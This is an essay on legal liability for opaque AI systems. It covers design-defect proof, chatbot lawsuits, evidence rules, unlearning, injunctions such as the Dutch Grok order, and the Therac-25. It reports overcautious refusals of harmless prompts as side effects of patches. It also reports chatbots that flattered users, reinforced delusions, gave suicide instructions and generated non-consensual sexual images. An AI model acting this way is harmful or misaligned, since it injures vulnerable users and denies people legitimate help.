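California, where most of the ChatGPT cases are pending, is relatively friendly to plaintiffs. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff there can prove that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

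### Proving the effects of a patch that nobody built

Suppose a patient takes a dangerous dose on the pharmacy chatbot's advice and sues, arguing that the developer should have trained it to decline questions about doses. In a state that follows the Restatement, the patient has to show that this patch was feasible, would have prevented the injury, and would not have introduced equal or greater dangers.

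Feasibility is probably the easiest of these to show. Developers routinely fine-tune models to refuse certain requests, and this developer may already have done so for other topics. But the patient has to propose a particular patch with particular training examples, because "a safer chatbot" is too vague to count as a design.

Showing that the patch would have prevented the injury is harder, because the model's answers are partly random. Suppose the original chatbot gives a dangerous dose in 30% of conversations like the patient's, and the patched one does so in 5%. Even if the patched chatbot fails only where the original would have failed, the patch prevents at least 25 of every 30 dangerous answers, or 83%. US civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than false, so 83% is enough.

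The answer can change if the patient used the chatbot often. Over 40 such conversations, treated as independent, the chance that the patched chatbot gives at least one dangerous dose is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87.$$

The developer could then argue that the patient would probably have received a dangerous answer anyway. The patient could reply that one bad answer among 39 good ones is less persuasive than a dozen bad ones. Experts cannot settle this by replaying the patient's chat log through a patched model, because the patient would have written something else after getting a different answer.

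The third requirement, about new dangers, is hard to prove because side effects are hard to measure. Suppose the patch would prevent 20 serious injuries per 100 million conversations. By the rule of three, ruling out a new danger of the same size with 95% confidence would require checking 15 million randomly chosen conversations and finding no such injury. Even 50% confidence, which is closer to the civil standard, would require about 3.5 million. Few plaintiffs could pay for a test that large, and a court would probably not demand one. More likely, the developer would name a particular danger, such as the patch failing people who need to know a dose in an emergency, and both sides' experts would test the patch on those cases.

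To run such tests, the plaintiff's experts need a sample of real conversations and the version of the model that the injured person used, which the developer may since have retired. The plaintiff has to ask the court to order the developer to hand over trade secrets and other people's private chats.

A plaintiff can avoid much of this by proposing an alternative that already exists. For the GPT-4o update that flattered users, the alternative is the previous version, which OpenAI restored within days. In the Uber crash, it would have been a car without the one-second delay and with Volvo's emergency braking left on. An age limit on a companion chatbot is similar, because anyone can predict, without understanding the model, that a child who is locked out can't talk to it. These alternatives still have side effects, such as some children moving to a chatbot with fewer safeguards, but the plaintiff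 has much less to predict.

### How a developer can answer

A recent lawsuit shows how a dispute about side effects might go. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. One obvious patch would make the model refuse to write tapering schedules.

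A developer could answer that some patients will stop their medicine whatever a chatbot does, and that stopping suddenly can be more dangerous than tapering badly. In IatroBench's motivating example, a model caused harm by refusing to tell a patient how to reduce a dose safely. The parents could respond by proposing a narrower patch that would have the model warn against stopping and urge the patient to call a doctor, but not write a tapering schedule. The developer might then argue that nobody can guarantee that fine-tuning will produce only this narrower behaviour, but the same is true of every change the developer makes, including the ones it chose to release.

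A developer can also argue that determined users would get around the proposed patch, or that the injured person misused the product. It can make either argument without showing that the patch would have harmed anyone else.

### Whom does the difficulty help?

If the plaintiff must prove that a patch would have had no serious side effects, opacity protects the developer and gives it a reason not to test patches. Suppose one company tests a safeguard on 50,000 conversations, finds no harm, and delays releasing it. The plaintiff can use the company's test records to help prove the case. A second company that never tested the safeguard has no such records and can tell the jury that the effects are unknown. Sharkey argues that one purpose of product liability is to force manufacturers to produce information about their products' risks, but this burden of proof would discourage them from producing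 it.

Courts could also make the opposite error. A jury meets one injured person and hears that a cheap filter would have prevented the injury. It doesn't meet the people the filter would have harmed, because nobody knows who they are. An expert could truthfully testify that CAST, one of the patches in PatchBench, made Llama 8B refuse far more harmful prompts, and the jury might never hear how many more harmless prompts the model also refused. A developer that rightly left the patch out because of this problem could lose. After enough such verdicts, developers would add a filter for every injury that might reach a court, regardless of how the filter affected other users.

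Much therefore depends on who has to produce the evidence about side effects. It makes sense for the plaintiff to show that the patch would have prevented the injury and for the developer to prove any side effects it relies on, because the developer has the model, the logs and usually the test results. California's rule is close to this. Such a rule removes the developer's incentive not to test, and a developer that tested the patch and found it harmful can still defend itself. But the rule does not help with side effects that neither side has thought of, and a court that ignores those will tend to overrate patches.

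### Is opacity itself the defect?

A plaintiff could try to avoid the question of patches by arguing that the developer should never have sold a system it could not explain. Under section 2(b), the plaintiff would still have to offer a readable system as the alternative. If a hospital uses an opaque score to decide which patients to monitor, and a short list of rules would predict equally well, the plaintiff has a strong alternative.

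The argument is much weaker for products such as large language models, where no readable system performs as well, because a less accurate alternative may fail under comment f. The plaintiff must also show that the opacity caused the injury. If the developer knew about a fault and ignored it, the inability to explain the model did not cause the injury.

Opacity can still make it easier to sue. Evans and Pasquale's *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software* examines software that recommends diagnoses or treatments to clinicians. Under a 2016 statute, the Food and Drug Administration can generally regulate such software only if its developer does not intend clinicians to be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations. Evans and Pasquale argue that courts will probably treat software the agency regulates as a product rather than a service. A developer that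 sells opaque software to hospitals would then face product liability claims that it might avoid if clinicians could review the software's reasoning.

It seems better to argue, more modestly, that a developer who cannot predict what its model will do has more reason to limit who uses it, monitor its answers and keep an earlier version ready. Each of these is a concrete alternative design, and a plaintiff can prove its value without explaining how the model works.

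### Evidence of later repairs

Developers often patch a system soon after it injures someone. In federal court, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits how plaintiffs can use the patch as evidence that a safer design was possible. The rule, reproduced in the U.S. Code as *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*, covers measures that would have made an earlier injury less likely. Plaintiffs cannot use them to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The court may admit them for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or proving that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes its feasibility.

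The rule exists mainly because people might put off repairs if juries could treat each repair as an admission of fault. Courts long disagreed about whether it applied to product liability, as Stephenson recounts in *Alone and Out of Excuses*, until a 1997 amendment settled that it does. The committee's note on the amendment, in Justia's *Rule 407*, also explains that the rule covers only changes made after the injury, so it does not exclude evidence of an earlier change, even if the manufacturer had already sold the product.

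That distinction is simple when a manufacturer redesigns a car part once, but a developer may update an AI system every few weeks. Waymo finished its school-bus update in November 2025. Suppose one of its cars had hit a child beside a school bus that October and another had hit a child in January 2026. Rule 407 would keep the first child's family from using the update to prove a defect, but would not stop the second child's family. If a court tried the cases together, it would have to tell the jury to consider the update for one family and ignore it for the other.

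It can also be unclear whether an update counts as a remedial measure. A new version of a chatbot may contain a hundred changes, and nobody may know whether any of them would have made an earlier injury less likely. A developer that invokes the rule will find it awkward to argue that the plaintiff's proposed patch would not have worked. If the developer claims that a patch would have made the product more dangerous, but later released that patch, the plaintiff can ask to introduce the release to contradict the claim. Whether the judge agrees may depend on how the developer phrases its defence.

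State courts have their own rules. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* follows the federal text closely. California has a comparable provision, but its supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the provision does not apply to strict product liability. Plaintiffs in the California chatbot cases may therefore be able to show a jury evidence of repairs that a federal court would exclude.

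### The chatbot cases

In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed one of the first lawsuits linking a chatbot to a suicide. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died that February after months of conversations with invented personas on the chatbot service Character.AI. The suit alleged that the service lacked proper safety measures and had not responded adequately when he wrote about harming himself, according to Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

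In 2025 the federal judge let the case go forward. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that she treated the chatbot as a product for these claims because they concerned specific design features, and that she was not prepared to hold that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment. At this early stage she ruled only on whether the case could proceed and did not decide whether a different design would have been safer.

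Garcia never had to prove this, because Character.AI, its founders and Google settled with her and with the plaintiffs in four other cases in January 2026, on undisclosed terms. By then Character.AI had made several of the changes that such suits call for. It announced safety features for teenagers in December 2024, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide linked to Character.AI*, and about a year later it stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company has since gone bankrupt.

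The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT was a defective product that gave detailed suicide instructions to a minor, and that OpenAI failed to warn parents. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI blames misuse because its terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer answers that Adam used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. The misuse defence seems weak, whatever the terms say, if OpenAI could foresee that people in distress would confide in a chatbot.

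Thubron also reports that OpenAI responded to the suit by barring ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, and that a month later it relaxed some restrictions on mental-health conversations. The plaintiffs could use the new limits to show that a safeguard was feasible, while OpenAI could argue from the relaxation that broad restrictions have drawbacks. Neither change shows whether the safeguards reduced or increased deaths.

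In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco. According to National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT has a "sycophantic design", reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. Sycophancy is a promising basis for their claims because OpenAI has publicly explained how one update caused it and has a less sycophantic version for comparison. But this evidence helps only users whose injuries the update could have caused.

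A related case shows why each injury needs its own proof. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions. Her estate sued in state court, and his sued in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge let both suits continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused his. Likewise, a patch that made ChatGPT respond better to suicidal users might have saved him but not her.

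OpenAI also disputes that ChatGPT is a product, calling it a "software based service" in the California cases. In October 2026 it made a similar argument in Florida, where victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing it (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on 25 November OpenAI was again asking the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If courts accept the argument, plaintiffs can still sue for negligence, but they will have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

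In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same month, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children to serious risks, as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) describe in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*. Because the states' suits rely on consumer law, the states may be able to win by proving that the marketing was misleading, without proposing a safer design. So far, no ruling in these cases has weighed a proposed safeguard against its side effects.

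### The European Union's approach

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires less of the injured person. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). Software counts as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, so a developer in Europe cannot use OpenAI's argument that a chatbot is a service. The developer might still argue that harmful text is only information, which the directive's introductory recitals exclude.

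Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to propose an alternative design. Courts must consider all the circumstances, so a developer could presumably still argue that adding the missing safeguard would have endangered other users. However, the directive has no equivalent of comment f on how much weight courts should give that danger.

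Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if a claimant faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The recitals published by the Council of the European Union give the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity, and the claimant need not explain why the system is hard to understand. A court must also presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court orders it to. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

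This reduces the advantage that opacity gives a developer, but how much depends on the country's usual standard of proof. Having to show only that a defect is likely is a real help to plaintiffs where courts normally demand a high degree of probability, but it may change little where the standard is already "more likely than not".

Under the directive, manufacturers can usually avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They cannot if the defect came from software within their control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A developer can therefore be liable for a harmful patch or a missing one, although the directive does not itself require anyone to supply updates.

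Developers of opaque algorithms may have another defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge, while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the developer knew. The defence will often fail because many side effects of patches are hard to predict but easy to discover once the system is running, as users found with ChatGPT's flattery. The recitals also state that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This is the closest the directive comes to treating opacity as a defect, though it makes the developer liable for the behaviour rather than for being unable to explain it.

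European courts may consider a later recall or other safety intervention when they decide whether a product was defective, whereas Rule 407 would generally keep evidence of a later repair from a US jury for that purpose. But under the directive, European courts cannot find a product defective solely because a better one, or an update, exists or comes out later. If a chatbot's developer releases a patch in March that prevents a certain kind of dangerous answer, someone injured in February can cite the patch but needs other evidence that the February version was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

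## What happens when a court orders a change to an algorithm?

Damages compensate people for past injuries. To prevent future ones, a court can issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it, backed by penalties for disobedience. An injunction against the maker of an opaque algorithm is often in effect an order to patch it.

Lemley and Casey argue from four premises that court orders to change an algorithm will often fail to work as intended, though they see the appeal of such orders. Companies often resist changes that a court orders, whereas a program follows its code, so compliance looks automatic once an engineer has translated the order into code.

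### Obedience without common sense

The first premise is that code applies an order without the exceptions people would make. If a court forbids a landowner to cut lumber on a property, no judge will hold the landowner in contempt for cutting down a rotten tree that is about to fall on the neighbour's house, because people read orders as allowing exceptions for good reasons. Lemley and Casey write that machines lack common sense, so a judge who forbids a self-driving car to cross a double yellow line would have to specify when it may do so to avoid a child, a deer or a squirrel.

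They published this in 2019, and it no longer holds for every kind of software. A current language model can usually recognise an exception like the rotten tree without anyone listing it. OpenAI's goblin instruction relied on this ability, since the model had to determine when a goblin was relevant. But models also misjudge context, as when they refuse to explain how to kill a Python process. A model that makes its own exceptions also no longer obeys automatically, and a user may talk it into an exception that the judge would not have allowed.

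Filters and hand-written rules still behave much as Lemley and Casey describe. The block on "Brian Hood" stopped ChatGPT from writing true statements about him as well as false ones. A filter can apply an order literally and a model can take some account of context, but a court can't count on the same safeguard to do both.

### Who can make the change?

The second premise is that the party before the court may be unable to change the system. Lemley and Casey expect courts to direct most orders at the system's owner, such as a police force that uses a discriminatory prediction tool. The owner may have neither the skill nor the legal right to alter the software. The court can then do little more than tell the owner to ask the supplier for a change, or to stop using the tool until the supplier makes one.

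This is less of a problem for most chatbots, because the developer runs the model on its own computers, is usually the defendant, and can change the product for every user at once. Courts have also ordered changes to products that customers already own. In a patent case that Lemley and Casey cite, a court ordered EchoStar to disable an infringing feature in video recorders in people's homes. Lemley and Casey worry that this is unfair to owners who had no part in the case, and think an "upgrade" that makes the whole product useless would go too far.

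The premise still holds for a hospital that buys a chatbot from a supplier that isn't a party to the case, and for models whose weights the developer has published. A court can order the developer to stop distributing the weights, but the developer can't patch the copies on other people's computers.

### Can a court order a model to forget?

The third premise is that the developer may not be able to remove a learned behaviour when ordered to. Lemley and Casey write that making a system "unlearn" something is much less straightforward than adding or deleting a written function, and may be impossible.

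In its usual technical sense, machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it becomes, as nearly as possible, the model that the developer would have got without certain training examples. Write $D$ for the training data, $S$ for the examples to remove and $A$ for the training procedure. An unlearning method $U$ starts from the finished model and aims for

$$U(A(D), S) \approx A(D \setminus S).$$

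Because training involves chance, a perfect method would produce each possible model as often as retraining without $S$ does.

Retraining always meets this definition, but it is very expensive for a large language model. A cheaper exact method splits the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. Removing one person's record then means retraining one model out of 20. But if 50 people ask for removal and their records are scattered at random, the expected number of models to retrain is

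$$20\,(1 - 0.95^{50}) \approx 18.5,$$

and almost all of the saving has gone.

Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead, for example by training it to do badly on the unwanted examples. This is more fine-tuning, so gradient overlaps can spread its effects too. The result is also hard to check, because the definition compares it with a retrained model, which the developer was trying to avoid producing. The developer can prompt the model for the removed material, but a model that fails to produce it for one prompt may still produce it for another. GPT-4o's bad answers similarly returned for some prompts after Dubiński and colleagues' corrective training.

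Even perfect unlearning may not give plaintiffs what they want, because it removes the influence of data, while many plaintiffs object to a model's behaviour. When ChatGPT made its false claim about Brian Hood, it may well have combined true reports incorrectly, so there may be no false document to remove. Removing the true reports could leave it with even less information to correct the mistake. Similarly, even if a developer deleted every recipe for a nerve agent from the training data, a capable model might still work one out from ordinary chemistry textbooks.

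Stopping a behaviour doesn't remove the data. Even if a filter blocks a song's lyrics, the model may still store them in its weights. The filter may satisfy a songwriter who objects to free copies, but not one who objects to the company training on the song without permission. A judge therefore has to know which complaint the order is meant to address.

Both kinds of removal have side effects. The models that Kassem and colleagues examined had lost knowledge of some school subjects as well as of weapons. In Borkar and colleagues' experiment, deleting some people's details could expose other people's. Better unlearning would not prevent that exposure, because unlearning aims to match a model trained without the deleted details, and that model can expose other people's details too.

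One reply to the third premise is that courts can often order a company to stop an output, whatever the model has stored. Developers can also make many behaviours much rarer without removing them completely, as Chen and colleagues' agents did with ten kinds of failure. Either remedy may be enough for a plaintiff, even though the premise is right that removal can't be guaranteed.

### Orders that change more than they should

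The fourth premise is that even a clear order has unintended effects. For example, cars avoid pedestrians by crowding onto freeways, or a pretrial tool that must ignore sex overstates women's risk. Lemley and Casey add that courts will more readily stop a new component than an old one with a long record. Stopping the new one can disrupt the larger system and leave a worse practice in place. If a court stops a flawed tool for predicting crime, the police go back to relying on the instincts of individual officers, some of whom are racist.

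A court-ordered change to an algorithm differs from a voluntary patch mainly because it is harder to undo. Voluntary patches have side effects too, but nobody concludes that developers should stop writing them, and some fixes reduce side effects, as Anthropic's newer classifiers did. A developer that discovers a bad side effect can reverse its own patch the same day, but a company under a court order risks contempt if it does so without going back to the judge.

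### Specific orders for unpredictable systems

Rule 65(d) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires every injunction to give its reasons, state its terms specifically, and describe in reasonable detail the acts it forbids or requires. Defendants need to know what would put them in contempt, so judges generally can't order them simply to obey the law. Lemley and Casey cite *Hughey v. JMS Development* (1996), in which an appeals court overturned an order not to discharge waste in violation of the Clean Water Act. The discharges came from a building site when it rained, and the order did not specify how the company should stop them. A developer ordered never to let its chatbot break the law would have a similar objection.

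Even if a court order specifies a method precisely, the next software update may change what that method does. Suppose a court had fixed the 0.2% braking threshold for the car whose software doubled its pedestrian estimates. Once an engineer corrected the estimates, the car would tolerate twice the risk before braking, and the company would still be following the order as written.

Orders about results avoid this, and Lemley and Casey think such orders are a likely compromise because the company can choose how to comply. But the developer of an opaque algorithm often can't promise a particular result. If the judge defines the forbidden output more exactly, violations become easier to prove but no easier to prevent.

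Courts can revise orders that work badly. Under Rule 60(b)(5), a judge may relieve a party from a final order if applying it in future "is no longer equitable". In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), a case about a settlement over jail conditions, the Supreme Court required a significant change in facts or law, and held that changes a party had anticipated would ordinarily not be enough. This could make it harder for a developer to get an order changed if it had agreed to the order after warning that any patch might have side effects. The developer would have to argue that giving a general warning is not the same as anticipating the particular side effect that appeared. A preliminary injunction, which lasts only until the court decides the case, is easier to change.

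Some orders are specific and easy to follow. Truth on the Market's *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap* describes a preliminary injunction that Amazon won against Perplexity, whose AI agent browses the web for users. Perplexity has appealed the injunction. If an order only requires a company to keep its agent off one website, an engineer can block the address in ordinary code without changing the model.

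### An agreement to keep guardrails

In October 2023 Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics, listing 500 songs. They later asked for a preliminary injunction that would restrict both its models' behaviour and their training data. Anthropic would have to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics, and it could not train future models on unauthorised copies.

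The parties agreed on the safeguards, and a judge approved the terms on 2 January 2025. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), Anthropic must maintain its guardrails and apply consistent ones to new models. It may change them if this does not "materially diminish" their effectiveness. If the publishers report that the guardrails are failing to block lyrics, Anthropic must investigate, then either explain when and how it will fix the problem or state clearly that it won't. The publishers can then take the matter to the court.

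The stipulation is a sensible way to deal with a system that nobody can make perfect, because it doesn't treat every failure as a violation and it lets Anthropic replace a clumsy filter with a better one. However, it doesn't quantify "materially." Suppose the old guardrails stop 98% of attempts to get lyrics and the new ones stop 96%. Anthropic could call that a drop of two percentage points, while the publishers could point out that twice as many attempts now succeed. The stipulation doesn't require anyone to measure either rate, so the publishers have to find failures by trying prompts themselves. It also sets no limit on side effects, such as refusing to quote a song whose copyright has expired.

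Universal described the agreement as "effectively acknowledging the merits of our claims", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord, ABKCO welcome court-approved guardrails in Anthropic AI dispute*. The agreement states that it is not an admission of liability.

In March 2025 the judge denied the publishers' other request, which concerned training. She also dismissed most of their claims but allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers’ AI Copyright Suit* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that the publishers had not shown that users generated copies of the lyrics, or that Anthropic had reason to know of it. That October the judge let the rewritten claims go forward, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Must Face Claims Over Users’ Song-Lyric Infringement*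 (2025).

### The Dutch order against Grok

A Dutch court was much stricter with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Around 29 December 2025, users of the social network X became able to edit pictures with Grok, and many used the feature to undress the people in them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The companies restricted the feature to paying users and added several safeguards during January.

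Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online sexual abuse, asked for an injunction. Before the hearing, lawyers for xAI and X denied that Grok could still produce such images of real people without their consent. On 9 March Offlimits met the lawyers, and later that day it got Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) relied on this test. The judge also noticed that the companies claimed both that Grok could not generate child abuse images and that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance.

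The order of 26 March forbids xAI to generate or distribute sexual images that show people living in the Netherlands undressed without their explicit consent. It also bans child abuse images in the Netherlands. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok can produce such images. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, both companies must confirm in writing how they have complied, and face a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, if they fail to comply.

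The order specifies a result and tolerates no failures. Suppose people make 10,000 attempts a day to get a forbidden image, and the safeguards stop 99.99% of them. On average one attempt succeeds each day, and the chance of at least one success on a given day is about 63%. For a 95% chance of a whole year without a success, the failure rate $p$ would have to satisfy

$$(1-p)^{3{,}650{,}000} = 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{1}{71{,}000{,}000}.$$

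By the rule of three, demonstrating such a rate with 95% confidence would take more than 200 million test attempts without a success.

xAI's lawyers argued that it was impossible to guarantee that nobody would abuse the platform, and that the company should not be punished for what malicious users did, according to CNA's *Dutch court orders xAI, Grok not to create, distribute non-consensual sex images*. The lawyers were probably right that no filter is perfect. But xAI also had a nearly certain way to comply, which was to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people. Unlike a ban on hitting pedestrians, this one has little to weigh against it except the convenience of people who want to alter photographs, so the strict order seems justified.

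The order may also reach well beyond the Netherlands. Grok does not check where the people in a picture live, so the claimant, Offlimits (2026), concludes that xAI can no longer offer the undressing function anywhere in the world. xAI might instead try to work out where people live, which would mean collecting more personal information about them.

The daily penalty is the same whether Grok produces one forbidden image that day or 10,000, so xAI saves nothing by cutting the number from 10,000 to 10. The penalty reaches its cap after 100 days of violations. A penalty per image would reward partial progress, but it would require someone to count the images.

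The best evidence is still the test that Offlimits ran before the judgment. There seem to be no public reports of an independent test since then, or of anyone collecting the penalty. In Britain, the MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). If she wins, the judge will face the same choice between ordering a method that the next version of Grok may make obsolete and ordering a result that xAI can't fully guarantee.

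### Orders to delete or withdraw a model

A court can avoid predicting a patch's effects by shutting the system down, which Lemley and Casey call the "robot death penalty". This requires no understanding of the fault, but it also removes everything useful the system does. They would reserve it for cases where there is strong evidence that the system does more harm than good and where no less intrusive remedy is available. They point out that if a fleet of cars shares what it learns, a court might have to stop every car unless engineers could isolate the faulty input.

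The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has obtained several orders to delete models, mostly through settlements. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial-recognition models built with users' photos. The agency alleged the company had misled users about facial recognition and about deleting their photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its app Kurbo had collected from children without proper parental consent.

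Deletion suits these cases well because the companies had obtained or kept the data improperly. It would do less to stop a model's harmful behaviour, since a company could train a new model on lawful data and get the same behaviour. When the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, its main complaint was that facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. So besides requiring Rite Aid to delete images and the algorithms built from them, the settlement banned it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

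Outsiders can easily check whether a shop has stopped using a system, but not whether a company has destroyed every copy of a model. The FTC relies largely on written statements from the companies, backed by penalties for lying or disobeying.

Lemley and Casey suggest a milder form of withdrawal for systems that keep learning. The developer would return to a version from before the fault appeared and modify it so that it does not develop the same fault. As with OpenAI's return to the previous GPT-4o, the developer would not have to understand the fault before going back.

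### Experts, monitors, staged orders and damages

Companies usually have to obey court orders quickly, and Lemley and Casey warn that rushed code is often bad. They want courts to delay implementation while the defendant develops and tests a fix, but people may get hurt in the meantime. A judge can reduce both risks with a staged order, which imposes a simple restriction at once and allows more time for a lasting repair. The pharmacy chatbot's developer, for example, might have to send all questions about doses to a human pharmacist immediately and return in 90 days with a tested patch.

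The judge can also appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert could run the old and new versions on the same sample of conversations and report every kind of answer that changed. The order could then set a statistical target. For example, the patched chatbot might have to give no dangerous answers to 30,000 independently chosen dose questions and refuse no more than 0.5% of ordinary questions. By the rule of three, meeting the first requirement puts the rate of dangerous answers below about one in 10,000. Such terms are specific enough for Rule 65(d), and a developer can check beforehand whether it meets them. The expert should keep the test questions secret, or the developer may tune the patch to them.

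Judges may dislike setting a tolerated rate, particularly for material such as child abuse images, where any number above zero looks like permission. They could make clear that the rate determines only when the company is in contempt, and that victims can still sue over each image.

For longer supervision, a court can appoint a special master, an official who oversees compliance on its behalf. Lemley and Casey draw on the history of orders to reform prisons and school districts. General orders often failed, so judges made them more and more detailed, and some appointed special masters. Lawyers regard these injunctions as among the most problematic, and a model that changes every few weeks could be even harder to supervise than a prison or school district. But if the order allowed it, a master with access to the model could at least approve the removal of a harmful patch within days.

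When a court awards damages, it leaves the choice of fix to the company. Lemley and Casey explain that under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it behaved reasonably, so the company rather than a court has to decide which precautions are worth their cost. The judge doesn't need to predict what any patch will do.

This works only for harms that people sue over. Suppose a patch to the pharmacy chatbot prevents 8 dangerous answers a month that would each cost the company $1,000 in damages, but causes 99 needless refusals that each do $100 worth of harm. The company saves $8,000, while the refusals do $9,900 worth of harm. Few of the people refused will sue over advice they never received, so the company has a financial incentive to release a patch that makes people worse off overall. Punitive damages for the dangerous answers would strengthen that incentive.

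## How do regulators check a software fix?

Safety regulators don't have to wait for a lawsuit, and they can deal with every copy of a product at once. But someone still has to judge whether the manufacturer's repair works. That judgment went badly wrong in the 1980s with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, even though engineers had written its software by hand and could read every line.

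### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it needed a far stronger electron beam, which hit a metal target before it could reach the patient. A turntable moved the target and other parts into place, so the strong beam could kill a patient if the turntable was in the wrong position. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) count six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

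After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position, and changed the machine so that a failure of this switch could no longer make it misread the position. In September 1985 AECL told a hospital that its analysis indicated "an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of at least 100,000.

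That claim was implausible from the start. If the switch accounted for a share $q$ of the risk, even a perfect repair would have left the remaining $1-q$, and the machine would have become safer by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-q}.$$

For the fix to cut the risk by a factor of 100,000, the switch would have to account for 99.999% of that risk. AECL had not shown that the switch caused even the Hamilton accident. *The Therac-25 Incidents* suggests that the company may have combined the switch's failure rate with those of other safety devices as if the failures were independent, and notes that such analyses tend to leave out software.

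AECL's claim also made the next injury harder to recognise. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns after treatment on a repaired machine. The hospital considered her chemotherapy as a possible cause and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. Its physicist later wrote that, because AECL had claimed to have made the machine safer, the staff had not suspected an overdose.

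In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, corrected it to "e" for electron, and started the treatment. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months after the treatment. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault, and the hospital put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same keystrokes gave another patient a fatal overdose.

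The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the fault at will. The fault depended on how fast the operator typed. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction made during that time, leaving the beam set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons. The last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, came from a different programming error. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the software then skipped a check of the turntable.

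In 1985, AECL could not make the Therac-25 fail, which was a more basic problem than not knowing the cause. The old machine would have passed any test that the repaired one passed. Knowing the cause of one fault isn't enough for a regulator to accept a fix either, because understanding the typing fault did nothing to correct the separate fault in the counter.

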